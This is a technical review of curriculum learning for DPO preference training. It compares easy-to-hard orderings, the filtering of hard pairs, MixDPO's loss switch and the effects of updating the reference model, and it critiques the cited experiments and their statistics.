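| Difficulty rank $d$ | Shuffled | Square-root pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 9 | 11.5 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The square-root schedule is the gentler of the two, but about a tenth of the pairs still get no updates over five epochs. About 95% of those pairs are in the hardest 30% of the ranking.

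These figures assume that each batch is a uniform sample from the eligible examples, the rule given in Platanios and colleagues' poster. Kumar and colleagues' paper describes drawing each batch from the pool but doesn't specify how, so the figures apply to their runs if they kept that rule. A loader that went through the pool without repeats would give somewhat different numbers, and their released code would show which sampler they used. Under any rule, though, the hard pairs enter late and have fewer steps in which to appear.

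A growing pool moves hard pairs later and also gives them less weight. Pang and colleagues found that models trained only on hard pairs do worse, so the lower weight could help even without a curriculum. This is easy to control for by sampling from the whole dataset throughout training, with probability proportional to $2(1-d)$, so that each pair gets the same exposure as under the growing pool but in no particular order.

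Kumar and colleagues didn't include that control among their five training methods. In one stage with a fixed reference, the growing pool cut the average harmful response rate to 13.9%, compared with 19.3% for the sorted runs and 23.5% for shuffled DPO. Nearly all of its advantage over sorting came from Qwen3, where the rate fell to 18.8%. On Llama 3, sorting did slightly better (16.5% against 18.3%). Under their score, a hard pair is one whose unsafe response resembles what the model already says. The overall improvement may therefore be surprising, because the growing pool spends most of its updates on pairs where the model was already closer to the safe answer. Their best method runs a separate growing pool inside each of three stages, so the pairs that get less exposure are the hardest in each third of the data.

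The schedule began in machine translation, where Platanios and colleagues (2019) reported up to 70% less training time and gains of up to 2.2 points of BLEU, a score that measures overlap with a human translation. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tried many curricula on German-English translation. Some reached the same quality sooner, but the results were highly sensitive to the difficulty measure and the schedule.

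*Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues, 2025) tests a curriculum on image generators. It groups image pairs by how far apart a reward model ranks them and adds one group at a time to a pool, which is sampled uniformly. On 150,000 image pairs, plain DPO raised Stable Diffusion's text-alignment score from 0.525 to 0.533, and the curriculum raised it to 0.541. The curriculum also improved the aesthetic score more than plain DPO did, but by a smaller margin. Reward models both set the order and supplied these scores, which favors the curriculum. A human study also found a preference for the curriculum, but its nine raters were collaborators, friends and relatives of the researchers. The same group's follow-up, *Curriculum-DPO++*, also makes the trainable part of the network grow along with the pool, on the theory that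 a large model overfits to the easy pairs early on.

### A grid of prompt complexity and score gap

A single easy-to-hard ranking must place a simple question with two nearly equal answers either before or after a complex question with one good answer and one terrible one. Li and Zhang (2025) avoid this choice in *2D-Curri-DPO*, which later appeared as *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*. They divide the data into a grid, with prompt complexity on one axis and the gap between the two answers' scores on the other, and train on one cell at a time. The two measures barely correlate on UltraFeedback, so no corner of the grid is close to empty.

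A schedule over a grid of prompt complexity and gap difficulty has to set the order in which training visits the cells. Suppose each axis has three levels, and (2, 1) means prompts of medium complexity with an easy gap. One path finishes all three gap levels for simple prompts before moving to medium ones, in the order (1, 1), (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 1) and so on. On this path the gap difficulty drops from its maximum back to its minimum twice. Swapping the axes makes the prompt complexity drop back instead. A diagonal path orders the cells by the sum of their two levels, so (1, 2) and (2, 1) come before (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1). Li and Zhang compare four fixed paths. They also mix data from the previous cell into the current one to reduce forgetting, and they replace the reference model when the policy has drifted far enough from it in KL divergence.

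They argue for starting in the easy corner because hard data gives updates that differ more from one pair to the next (higher gradient variance), which makes the start of training unstable. The proof assumes that the implicit margin follows the score gap and that the gradient weight varies widely among pairs with close answers. The second assumption fails for the reason already given, but it is true that the weight is most sensitive to the margin when the margin is near zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising the margin from 0 to 10 lowers the weight from 0.5 to 0.27, while raising it from 50 to 60 lowers the weight from 0.007 to 0.002. With $\beta = 0.01$, raising the margin from 0 to 10 lowers the weight only from 0.5 to 0.475, so even this weaker version of the assumption depends on $\beta$.

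Label noise is a sounder argument for the same conclusion. At the first training step, every pair has weight 0.5, and a wrong label reverses the direction of the pair's gradient. If labels are correct with probability $p$, the average gradient is $2p-1$ times the gradient under a correct label, and the gradient's variance is proportional to $4p(1-p)$. Under Bradley-Terry, a reward gap of 2 gives $p = 0.88$, so the average gradient is 76% of its size under correct labels and the variance factor is 0.42. With a gap of 0.5, the average gradient is only 24% of that size and the variance factor is 0.94.

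Noisier updates on hard pairs don't by themselves favor an easy-to-hard order. Later updates correct noise from early in training, but noise from the end stays in the final model. With a constant step size, the variance argument would therefore favor putting the noisy pairs first. It supports an easy-to-hard order only if early updates have a lasting effect, for example by determining the region the model ends up in, or if the step size shrinks enough to suppress the late noise.

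According to the study's text, gradient variance rises as the two responses get closer and their "pairwise distinguishability" (PD) falls. But in the table of measured variances, the column that seems to fit that description is labelled "high PD". The table probably uses PD for the difficulty rank, as the paper does when it builds the grid, where a higher level means a harder pair with a smaller gap. On that reading the table supports the text, but if PD means the gap itself, the table contradicts it.

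The results don't depend on that argument. On Arena-Hard, the win rates were:

| Training | Win rate (%) | Difference from standard DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 35.2 | |
| Random-stage control | 34.5 | −0.7 |
| Score-gap curriculum | 38.5 | +3.3 |
| Best fixed path through the grid | 41.2 | +6.0 |
| Self-paced path | 41.8 | +6.6 |

The random-stage control is the most valuable row in the table because most papers on preference curricula leave it out. Dividing training into stages with randomly assigned pairs did not improve the score, so the stages alone do not explain the 6.7-point difference between the control and the best fixed path.

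Some of the remaining differences could be chance. If each of Arena-Hard's 500 prompts were an independent win or loss, a win rate near 38% would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the difference between two such rates would have one of about 3. Comparing models on the same prompts reduces the true error, but variation between training runs adds to it. By that rough standard, the difference between the control and the best grid is probably real, while the score-gap curriculum's 4-point gain over the control is less certain. The 0.6-point difference between the fixed and self-paced paths means very little. If the best of the four paths was chosen on the same benchmark, its reported score is also biased upward.

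All the methods shared one set of hyperparameters. This avoids the common practice of tuning only the new method, but it doesn't make the comparison neutral. A $\beta$ or learning rate that suits a policy whose reference model keeps changing may be worse for one with a fixed reference. A fairer test would tune $\beta$ and the learning rate for each method with the same budget. The control partly eases this concern, because it went through the same kind of staged training and gained nothing.

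If part of each cell is repeated during the next one, every cell except the last, which is the hardest, also gets a few extra updates. Random stages would spread those updates evenly over easy and hard pairs. Li and Zhang didn't run the grid from hard to easy either. Such a run could show whether the benefit depends on starting with the easy corner, or whether training on groups of similar pairs would do as well in any non-random order.

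### Self-paced schedules

A fixed path moves to the next cell whether or not the policy has learned the current one. A self-paced schedule measures the policy to choose what comes next. This addresses the problem of outdated difficulty scores, but it adds a rule that can itself be wrong.

*Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) selects pairs within each batch and treats scheduling as a contextual bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly picks an option, sees a reward for that option only, and adjusts. A small scheduler picks pairs, the policy trains on them, and the scheduler then uses a reward to update its parameters. One term of the reward is larger for pairs with a larger implicit margin, so that ambiguous or mislabelled pairs don't dominate. The other is larger when the policy gives the chosen response a low probability, which the paper treats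 as uncertainty.

The two terms conflict. The first favors pairs with large margins, but DPO gives these pairs the smallest gradient weights, so a scheduler that used only this term would fill batches with pairs that barely change the policy. The second term also makes long responses look uncertain unless it is corrected for length.

*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses a different selection rule, for reinforcement learning in which each user has a separate reward model. The preferences of some users are hard to reach directly from the starting policy, so its method, CurriPO, trains on other users first. At each stage, it considers only users whom the current policy already serves to some minimum degree and picks the hardest of them, the one it serves least well. When the minimum was set to zero, so that the rule always picked the worst-served user, mean satisfaction across users fell from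 0.365 to 0.208.

The paper also reports a control close to the random-stage one, which shuffled the sequence of intermediate users that CurriPO had found and kept the same number of stages and the same budget for each. The shuffled order did worse in every comparison. This supports ordering more clearly than the evidence in most DPO papers, but the test favors CurriPO, which chose each step because it was reachable from the one before. Shuffling the steps creates jumps that the original path was built to avoid. The stages also represent different people's preferences, rather than different levels of clarity as in a sorted set of preference pairs.

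### Restarts

Mixing in the previous cell and keeping easy pairs in the pool are both defenses against forgetting. A third is to go through the whole sorted dataset again. Dragomir, Brad and Ionescu (2026), in *CLewR*, sort preference pairs for machine translation from easy to hard and restart the same order at every epoch. A model that has drifted away from the easy pairs by the end of one epoch meets them again at the start of the next. Every pair gets exactly as many updates as with shuffling, so unlike a growing pool, this schedule changes the order and nothing else. (Kumar and colleagues' sorted runs, which used a fixed order for five epochs, would be the same schedule if the order started over each time.)

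CLewR treats a pair as easiest when its two translations are least similar, by an average of three similarity metrics. This is not quite the same as a large score gap, because two dissimilar translations can both be good. One of the paper's easy examples pairs "My head was down and I was crying the whole time" with a version that mentions falling tears, and both are good English. In one of its hard examples, artisans shape clay "masterfully" in the chosen translation and "skillfully" in the rejected one. The hard pairs therefore include many with arbitrary preference labels, and the easy pairs may too.

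Dragomir and colleagues compared three ways of ordering the pairs on translation between English and six Romance languages: shuffling, Curri-DPO's separate stages, and restarts. Their plain DPO baseline is DPOP, a variant that adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Their version of Curri-DPO kept the original reference model throughout, so the comparison covers the stages without the reference updates used in Pattnaik and colleagues' best version. The scores below are averages over the six languages and three training runs, and they come from COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations.

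| Model and direction | Shuffled | Curri-DPO stages | CLewR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, from English | 85.94 | 85.64 | 86.11 |
| Gemma 2, into English | 87.77 | 87.27 | 87.65 |
| Qwen2.5, from English | 82.90 | 81.90 | 82.74 |
| Qwen2.5, into English | 87.42 | 86.77 | 87.10 |
| Llama 3.1, from English | 87.05 | 86.94 | 86.85 |
| Llama 3.1, into English | 87.82 | 87.75 | 87.83 |

Separate stages did worse than shuffling in all six rows. CLewR beat the stages in five rows but beat shuffling in only two, once by a hundredth of a point. By BLEU, CLewR did worse than shuffling in all six. Results for individual languages were broadly similar. With Gemma 2, the stages beat shuffling by COMET in one of twelve combinations of language and direction (English to Galician), and CLewR beat it in six.

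Restarts helped much more with two other training methods, CPO and ARPO, which have no reference model. For translation into English, CLewR raised Gemma 2's BLEU score from 36.4 to 40.3 with CPO and from 37.7 to 40.4 with ARPO. Over 20 combinations of model and training method, the paper reports 13 significant improvements, 4 with no clear change and 3 where the curriculum made results worse. The 20 aren't independent, since many are variants of ARPO on the same models and data. One of the improvements is over a run that had collapsed, as Llama 3.1 with CPO scored only 1.5 BLEU for translation out of English without CLewR and 4.0 with it. When GPT-5.1 judged Gemma 2's translations out of English, CLewR raised the score with CPO but slightly lowered it with ARPO and its variants.

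The order helps CPO and ARPO but not DPO, perhaps because only DPO uses a reference model. Without one, pairs that the model already gets right start with small weights, so a pair's difficulty affects training from the first step, whereas in DPO every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. Nobody has tested this explanation. Dragomir and colleagues instead suggest that the reference model weakens DPO's training signal, because it usually prefers the chosen translation already, and subtracting its preference leaves a smaller margin. But a smaller margin gives a pair a larger weight in the DPO gradient, so the subtraction should strengthen the signal.

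The paper also includes GemmaX2, a model its developers had already tuned for translation. It trained for a single epoch, so its curriculum was one sorted pass without restarts. The results were mixed. With ARPO, sorting lowered BLEU from 38.5 to 37.8 for translation from English and raised it from 40.5 to 41.5 for translation into English, and the best overall results came from shuffled DPOP. The smaller gains may be due to the model's earlier tuning, as Dragomir and colleagues propose, or to the lack of restarts. Running the other three models for a single sorted epoch would separate the two explanations.

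## Deciding what to do with the hardest prompts and pairs

A run that sorts its pairs from easy to hard contains a filtered run. A copy of the policy saved halfway through has trained only on the easier half of the data, and if the finished policy is no better than that copy, the developer should have stopped there. Showing hard data last therefore competes with not showing it at all. It also competes with keeping the hard data but changing the loss or the chosen responses. (The growing pool's low exposure for hard pairs is a mild form of dropping them.)

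### Dropping hard pairs

Gao and colleagues compared sorting pairs from easy to hard with dropping the hard ones. They trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on all pairs shuffled, all pairs sorted by validation loss, or only the easiest 50% or 60%, shuffled. They ran each setting three times on UltraFeedback and on Argilla-7K, a smaller and cleaner collection, and used a reward model to score checkpoints during training. Performance in the sorted runs declined once training reached the hard pairs, which lowered the win rate by 9.4% overall. Until then, sorted easy pairs did about as well as shuffled easy pairs, so nearly all the benefit came from leaving out hard pairs rather than from the order.

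The learning rate was tuned for shuffled training on all the data and reused elsewhere, which favored the baseline. On Mistral with Argilla-7K, mixing random pairs into every sorted batch did not prevent the decline, which counts against forgetting as the cause. Changing the learning rate did not help either.

Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, keeps the easiest half of UltraFeedback and trains on it in easy-to-hard order. With Llama 3 8B, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.9% on AlpacaEval 2, against 18.2% for plain DPO, and 24.1% against 15.9% on Arena-Hard. However, they took the plain DPO scores from an earlier paper. When Pang and colleagues trained Selective DPO themselves and used GPT-4.1 as the judge, its raw win rate was higher than DPO's (30.4% against 16.8%), but its length-controlled win rate was slightly lower (8.9% against 9.4%). Much of the gain may therefore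 come from longer answers, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge the method tends to produce.

Dropping pairs by difficulty can also remove whole subjects. Gao and colleagues read some of the Argilla-7K pairs near the point where performance began to fall. The labels were correct, but the tasks included adding a 15-digit number to an 8-digit one and translating Japanese into Filipino. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Mistral scored 30.4% after plain DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. A chat benchmark would not have shown this drop, part of which occurred because the model often gave the right answer in a chatty style that GSM8K doesn't accept.

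The hardest pairs looked different. In one, the prompt asked whether a sentence about paying for World Cup tickets followed from a text, with the options yes, no and impossible to say. The rejected answer was "Yes." The chosen one began "Oh my gosh!" and rambled about passports. In the easiest pairs, gushing answers like this were rejected. A policy that has learned from the easy pairs to avoid that style is then trained to prefer it at the end of a sorted run.

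### Dropping hard prompts

Xiao and colleagues studied difficult prompts, using pairs that the policy wrote itself. For each UltraFeedback prompt they sampled five responses from the policy, scored them with a reward model, and made the highest-scoring response the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. They ranked prompts by mean reward and trained one policy on the hardest quarter. For comparison, they drew three random samples of the same size from the other three quarters and trained a policy on each. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

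| Starting model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts, average | Easier prompts, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 18.10 | 24.23 | 29.53 | 28.15–30.83 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.63 | 25.96 | 28.62 | 28.32–28.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.75 | 34.31 | 34.76 | 34.45–35.25 |

The hard prompts still improved every model. They gave Tulu about half the gain that easier prompts did, and gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct almost the same gain as easier prompts. When Xiao and colleagues trained Tulu on each quarter separately, results improved steadily from the hardest quarter to the easiest.

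They attribute the difference between models to capacity. But Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have the same number of parameters and start from the same pretrained model, so capacity can't mean size here. The difference lies in their later training, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had more of it.

They then trained Tulu on all the prompts from easy to hard. The length-controlled win rate was 33.78%, compared with 34.37% in random order, and the raw win rate was 34.84%, compared with 36.46%. This is the clearest null result for ordering by prompt difficulty, but it covers one model and one benchmark. Tulu's three runs on easier prompts differed by 2.7 points, so the experiment could have missed a gain or loss of a point or two, though a large gain is unlikely in that setting.

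Dropping the hardest prompts worked better than ordering prompts from easy to hard. In the October 2025 version of the paper, removing the hardest 30% of prompts raised Tulu's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.37% to 36.87%. The paper suggests tuning the fraction to drop on that same benchmark, which will somewhat inflate the best fraction's score. Arena-Hard is a cleaner check, and the score there rose only from 39.2% to 39.8%.

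The revision by Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, drops far more. It keeps only the easiest 30% of prompts.

| Tulu 3 8B trained on | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 34.37 | 38.8 |
| Random 30% | 33.48 | 34.1 |
| Easiest 30% | 38.89 | 40.1 |

The full-data score on Arena-Hard differs by 0.4 points between the two versions, which is most of the 0.6-point gain in the first. The comparison with a random 30% of the prompts matters more for interpreting the table. Training on the easy prompts scores 6 points higher on Arena-Hard than training on a random sample of the same size, so they are better training data prompt for prompt. But it scores only 1.3 points higher than training on the full dataset, so the case for dropping the rest is mostly that training costs 70% less and the results are no worse.

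### Improving the chosen responses

Hard prompts might give poor results because the policy rarely answers them well, so the "chosen" response is often poor. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen response has the dominant influence on DPO, so improving the chosen responses is a natural fix.

Xiao and colleagues tried two fixes on Tulu, each in two settings, and neither clearly improved on the baseline's length-controlled win rate of 34.37%. Taking the best of 20 samples for the hard prompts instead of the best of 5 gave 33.64% and 33.17%. Taking the chosen responses from the much larger Llama 3 70B Instruct gave 34.41% and 26.08%.

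They conclude that the cause is the model's capacity, not poor chosen responses. The evidence does not fully support this. If a prompt's rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of 5 samples is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it. Choosing from 20 samples instead of 5 therefore improves the chosen response by only 0.7 standard deviations on average, and on a prompt where nearly every sample is wrong, that response is probably still wrong. The 70B responses are better but in another model's style, so DPO can learn to distinguish the two models' styles instead of good answers from bad ones. In the run that scored 26.08%, the answers became about a quarter longer, which fits this explanation.

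### Changing the loss

Pang and colleagues kept the hard pairs but stopped using them as comparisons. When they tested three subsets of UltraFeedback, training on the small-gap pairs gave the worst results. It also reduced the loss more slowly and left a smaller margin between chosen and rejected responses. They attribute this to likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both responses.

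Displacement is possible because the loss depends only on the implicit margin. A policy that lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 10 and the rejected one's by 60 has a margin of 50, the same as a policy that raises the chosen one's by 25 and lowers the rejected one's by 25. When two responses share most of their words, lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's too.

Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs by score gap $G$ and changes the loss when the gap falls below a threshold $\tau$:

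$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(\beta\, m_\theta) & \text{if } G \ge \tau \\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{|y_w|}\displaystyle\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) & \text{if } G < \tau \end{cases}$$

The second line is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response and does not use the rejected one. With $\tau = 0.5$, it applies to about 12% of UltraFeedback, the pairs that come last. This loss makes sense even when the label is random, because the two responses are about equally good and imitating either one does little harm.

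On Llama 3 8B, MixDPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 9.4% to 14.4% and the MT-Bench score from 5.94 to 6.17. It lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 20.4% to 16.6%, so the paper's claim of consistent gains across three benchmarks doesn't hold for that model. On Mistral, MixDPO kept the GSM8K score at 38.5%, the same as before preference training, while plain DPO lowered it to 30.5% and Selective DPO to 28.5%. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that filtering out hard pairs reduces mathematical skill.

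MixDPO changes both the order and the loss, so its score alone can't show which change helped. An ablation on Llama 3 8B compares four runs: DPO in random order, DPO on sorted pairs, sorted DPO that stops before the hard pairs, and sorted DPO that switches to the supervised loss for the hard pairs. The last three train identically up to the hard pairs, so any difference among them comes from how they handle those pairs. Pang and colleagues report that sorting and the change of loss each improved the results.

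The step from random order to sorted order is less secure. For their main comparison they used a plain DPO model that another group had released, while they tuned the learning rate for their own method. If the ablation uses that released model as its random-order run, more than the order differs. Together with Gao and colleagues' experiments, the tests so far cover most of the possible combinations:

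| Order | Hard pairs with DPO loss | Hard pairs dropped | Hard pairs with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Both papers | Gao and colleagues | Neither |
| Easy to hard | Both papers | Both papers | Pang and colleagues |

The missing experiment would train with DPO on the easy pairs in shuffled order, then finish with the supervised loss. If it matched MixDPO, sorting the easy pairs would be unnecessary. Gao and colleagues' result for easy pairs suggests that the two might perform similarly.

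MixDPO is also fragile. Raising $\tau$ from 0.5 to 1 lowered the length-controlled win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%, below plain DPO, and raising it to 1.5 lowered the win rate to 3.8%. In another test, Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next-hardest tenth, so that the hardest pairs got the DPO loss, and the win rate fell to 8.7%. They present this as robustness to noise because the result is close to the baselines, but the swap removed the whole gain over plain DPO. Either DPO training on the hardest tenth is unusually harmful, or the method depends on a cutoff that happened to work well. Repeated runs at several thresholds near 0.5 would help to tell which.

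### Why the findings differ

Xiao and colleagues measured difficulty by mean reward, Pang and colleagues by score gap, and Gao and colleagues by validation loss. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4's score gaps overlapped heavily across their easy, medium and difficult groups, but Pang and colleagues found a clear correlation between score gap and validation loss. A developer who drops the hardest half by one measure may keep many pairs that another measure would remove.

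Difficulty can also be a reason to keep a pair. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects hard pairs, meaning those with a small gap in DPO's implicit reward, and reports that 10% of the data beat the full dataset in over 67.5% of its reward-model comparisons. A gap near zero means that the model has not yet learned the pair, but the better response may still be obvious to a judge, so such pairs can be both clean and informative. Gao and colleagues' hardest pairs, in contrast, have large negative margins, which often indicate a wrong label.

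Label noise explains only part of the harm. *Less is More* (2025) traces the problem to noisy pairs that shrink the parameters DPO learns, and selects pairs with large margins as a remedy. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues assumed access to an oracle reward model, which gives the true reward, to separate difficulty from other factors. Easier pairs still gave better results than harder ones, particularly for small models, and the easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset.

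That advantage for small models agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the best share of the data to use grew with model size. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison of two 8-billion-parameter models, earlier training mattered too. A filter tuned on a weak model may therefore discard data that a stronger one could use.

The source of the responses also matters. Gao et al. and Pang et al. trained on fixed responses written by other models, while Xiao et al. sampled from the policy once, before training. Reinforcement learning samples new responses throughout training, and the advice can reverse. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) trained models on reasoning problems with GRPO and found that the hardest examples gave the largest gains, up to 47%, and the easiest gave the smallest. The useful hard examples were problems the model struggles with but occasionally solves.

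A prompt gives GRPO no training signal when all the sampled answers are right or all are wrong. With a success rate of $p$ and eight answers, the chance of a mixed group is $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$. That is 34% at a success rate of 95%, 57% at 10%, and 8% at 1%. Fairly hard problems are therefore the most useful for training and nearly impossible ones the least. DPO with a reward model has no such cutoff, since five answers to an easy prompt will almost always get different scores. When all five answers to a hard prompt are wrong, the reward model still ranks one highest, perhaps for its style.

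This doesn't settle the question for GRPO, because Wibisono and colleagues found that easier pairs worked better there too. They defined difficulty by the reward gap between two responses, not by how often the model solves a problem, which may explain the disagreement.

### A procedure for choosing

No published cutoff carries over reliably to a new model and dataset, but a few small runs can show what the hard data is worth:

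1. Sort the data by the difficulty score and cut it into four equal slices. Draw three random slices of the same size from the whole dataset.
2. Train a separate policy on each of the seven slices, from the same starting model, with the same number of steps and the same $\beta$.
3. Score all seven on a set of prompts kept apart from the final benchmarks, and include any skill that the hard slice contains a lot of, such as mathematics.
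4. Train on everything except the hardest slice and compare the result with training on everything.

The seven runs and the leave-out run together use 2.5 times the compute of one full run. Pang and colleagues report that a full UltraFeedback run takes about 40 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, so the whole procedure would take about 100 minutes on the same hardware, plus time for judging.

The random slices show how well an average slice does and how much results vary by chance. Xiao and colleagues made a similar comparison, but drew their samples only from the easier prompts. On Tulu, the hardest quarter did 5.3 points worse than the easier samples, twice the spread among those samples. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it did less than half a point worse, which is within the spread, so there is little reason to drop that quarter.

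If the hardest slice does as well as the random slices, the developer should keep it and test the easy-to-hard order. If it does worse but still improves on the starting model, the developer should use step 4 to decide, because a slice can improve the model on its own yet add nothing to the rest of the data. Training on Tulu's hardest quarter alone raised the win rate by 6 points, yet removing that quarter from the full dataset slightly improved the result. If the slice leaves the model no better than it started, someone should read a few hundred of its pairs. The developer should relabel or drop pairs with wrong labels. If the labels are correct but the tasks are difficult, the developer could try the supervised loss or a stronger starting model.

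When dropping the hardest data works better than keeping it, the curriculum has to beat random-order training on both the filtered and full datasets. The filtered run also needs its own learning-rate schedule. A checkpoint from the middle of a sorted run may understate the benefit of dropping the hard data, because training stopped while the learning rate was still high.

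## Keeping or moving the reference model

Training on shuffled pairs usually keeps one reference model throughout, but training in stages gives the developer a natural point to replace it with the latest copy of the policy. Pattnaik and colleagues did this in Curri-DPO, and later developers of curricula have copied them. Updating the reference model loosens the constraint on the policy whatever the order of the pairs, so a developer needs to know the size of that effect before crediting a gain to the order.

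### Three stages as one stage with a lower beta

For a reward $r$, the best policy under DPO's objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose a developer trains all the way to that policy, makes it the new reference, and trains again on pairs that express the same reward. The second round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so after $K$ rounds

$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

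where $\pi_0$ is the original reference. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) states this as a theorem: $K$ rounds with a moved reference end at the same policy as one round with a fixed reference and $\beta/K$.

If two responses have rewards that differ by 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal margin between them with a fixed reference is $1/0.1 = 10$. If the reference is moved between stages, three stages each add 10, for a total of 30 relative to the original model. A single run with a fixed reference and $\beta \approx 0.033$ would also end at 30. Comparing the staged run with an ordinary run at the same $\beta$ therefore in effect compares $\beta \approx 0.033$ with $\beta = 0.1$.

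The same arithmetic applies to responses that are almost equally good. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by only 0.1, one round at $\beta = 0.1$ makes the better one 2.7 times as likely. Three rounds make it 20 times as likely, and ten rounds make it 22,000 times as likely. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) derives the same update and argues that each round brings the policy closer to the one that the preferences imply, in which a response's probability is proportional to $e^{r}$. But with enough rounds the policy must move away from that distribution, because nearly all the probability ends up on the single highest-reward response.

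In a curriculum, the stages contain different pairs and may imply different rewards, $r_1$ to $r_K$. With a moved reference the rewards add up:

$$\pi_K \propto \pi_0\, e^{(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_K)/\beta}$$

With a fixed reference and full training in each stage, the final policy would be $\pi_0\, e^{r_K/\beta}$, which depends only on the last stage. Moving the reference preserves what the policy learned in earlier stages, which is a good reason to move it when the last stage has the hardest and noisiest pairs.

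Moving the reference model also preserves mistakes. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that when noisy preferences bias the policy in one round, the bias enters the next reference and can grow from round to round. Easy-to-hard ordering gives some protection, because the cleanest labels shape the early references and no reference is trained on the last stage.

### The weight reset

Moving the reference also changes how strongly each pair affects the policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair with an implicit margin $m$ of 20 has a gradient weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ of 0.12. When the current policy becomes the reference, the margin resets to 0 and the weight returns to 0.5, about four times as large.

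Moving the reference model can be useful because a large margin doesn't mean that the policy prefers the chosen response. In *sDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. The average for their supervised fine-tuned model was −38.6, though length may explain part of this, since longer responses have lower log-probabilities. On a typical pair with a margin of 20, the policy would still favor the rejected response by 18.6, yet the pair's weight would already have fallen to 0.12. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) makes a similar case for moving the reference in late curriculum stages, where the chosen response may be very improbable under the original one.

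How much does the reset matter in a run of ordinary length? A toy model gives a rough idea. Suppose one pair comes up regularly throughout training and its margin grows at a speed $c$ times its weight. Solving for the margin after time $t$ gives

$$m + \frac{e^{\beta m} - 1}{\beta} = ct$$

Now choose the training time so that the margin reaches 20 with a fixed reference and $\beta = 0.1$, and use the same training time throughout:

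| $\beta$ | Fixed reference | Reference moved twice | Fixed reference, $\beta/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 31 | 31 |
| 0.01 | 38 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

The last two columns agree exactly, and the algebra shows that they do so for any $\beta$ and any number of equal stages. In this model, the equivalence with $\beta/K$ survives even when no stage trains to its optimum. The benefit is much smaller than the factor of three in the ideal case, and at $\beta = 0.01$ it nearly vanishes, because the weights hardly fall in the first place. (The model leaves out the factor of $\beta$ in front of the gradient. Adam and similar optimizers largely cancel it by rescaling each update.)

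Neither calculation describes a real curriculum. The first assumes that every stage reaches its optimum, but a stage is usually a few passes over a few thousand pairs. A pair with a single label has no finite optimum, since a larger margin always lowers its loss. The second, a toy model, does not assume that stages reach an optimum, but it treats each pair independently and repeats it in every stage.

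Most curricula show each pair in only one stage, so resetting the reference model restores only the weight that the pair lost through generalisation from other pairs. This loss may be large in Curri-DPO, because all three pairs for a prompt have the same chosen response, and raising its probability in the first stage also increases the margins of the pairs in the next two. The loss may be very small in a dataset with one pair per prompt.

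The reset also applies to pairs where the policy has shifted toward the rejected response. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair with a margin of −20 has a weight of 0.88. Updating the reference model lowers that weight to 0.5, so the pair loses the extra weight that would have helped correct the error.

### Curri-DPO

Pattnaik and colleagues took 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts, built three preference pairs for each from GPT-4's scores, and trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, in three stages from easy to hard. They reported MT-Bench results, as well as win rates against the starting model on the Vicuna (80 questions) and WizardLM (218 questions) test sets and on 1,000 held-out UltraFeedback prompts.

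| Training on the three sets of pairs | MT-Bench | Vicuna | WizardLM | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, random order, fixed reference | 6.91 | 84.3 | 74.7 | 79.3 |
| Stages by GPT-4 score, fixed reference | 6.94 | 85.0 | 81.6 | 83.2 |
| Stages by GPT-4 score, moved reference | 7.43 | 90.7 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| Stages by log-probability, fixed reference | 7.36 | 85.1 | 77.4 | 82.3 |
| Stages by log-probability, moved reference | 7.01 | 91.8 | 85.5 | 83.8 |

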